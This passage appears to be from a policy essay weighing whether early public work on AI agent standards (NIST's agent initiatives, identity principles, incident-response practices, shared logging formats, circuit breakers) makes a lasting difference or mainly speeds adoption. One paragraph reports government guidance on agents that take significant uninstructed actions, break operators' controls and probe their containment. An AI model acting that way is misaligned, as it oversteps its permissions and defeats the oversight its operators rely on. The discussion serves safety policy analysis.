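Some public programmes are meant to bring about the wider deployment that a safety researcher might regard as spillover. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), aims to ensure that agents are "widely adopted with confidence". In its February 2026 launch statement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST warns of "stunted adoption" if people lack confidence in agents' reliability. In its request for advice on agent security,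 which Rabanser and colleagues quote in their reply, the government also expresses concern about problems "stymieing widespread adoption".

NIST's project on agent identity has "Accelerating the Adoption" in its title. In October 2026 it published ten design principles, under which every agent would have its own identity, minimal and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. These would help with the attribution gap. However, Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully satisfy them all.

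The Singapore Consensus describes reliability and security concerns as leading bottlenecks to AI adoption, and calls progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Trout and colleagues hope insurance will also encourage adoption, and cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors.

Wider use is a goal of these programmes. Better-designed standards would increase it, so someone who thinks wider use would be harmful has to dispute the goal itself. Outside work on the same standards also makes less difference because these programmes exist. NIST's identity project received more than 600 responses to its first paper, so one more contributor may change little unless they raise a problem the others have missed.

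Some government guidance focuses on handling incidents rather than on adoption. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says the practices cover agents that take significant uninstructed actions and break their operators' controls. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find weaknesses in their containment, and to build ways to shut them down quickly. Even here, NIST suggested that the practices could reinforce public confidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

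### Can a few months make a lasting difference?

Supporters of early public research reply that it can matter even if companies would eventually do the same work. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure, including circuit breakers and monitoring across many agents, is cheaper to build while agent networks are forming and may be expensive or impossible to add later.

Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of connected agent systems quadrupled each year, it would double every six months, so a safeguard that arrived six months late would have to be fitted to twice as many existing systems.

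Electrical safety offers a precedent. In 1894, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. Its standards were voluntary, but some later became part of building codes. In 1996 it issued a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the national electrical code began requiring them in 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements may have contributed. Trout and two of his co-authors work for a company that maintains a standard for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

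Public research can also shape the defaults in agent software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing a common, vendor-neutral format for recording agents' actions. If frameworks adopt such a format early, companies that would never have studied fault tracing will still keep records that investigators can compare.

Publishing a standard early can have a longer-lasting effect than publishing a capability improvement early. If a university publishes a voting method four months early, its effect on capability largely fades once companies would have found the method themselves. A good log format published four months early can matter for longer, because developers may build on it for years. But some capability research also sets lasting defaults, and a widely adopted protocol for delegation could make longer pipelines easier to build for just as long.

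Early standards can also preserve mistakes. Trout and colleagues warn that lawmakers could lock in a premature standard that has little to do with actual risk. The circuit breaker that stopped a repair just as it was about to succeed harmed one platform, and that platform's engineers could correct it. If a popular framework had made the same rule its default, many companies would have inherited the fault, and some might have switched the breaker off.
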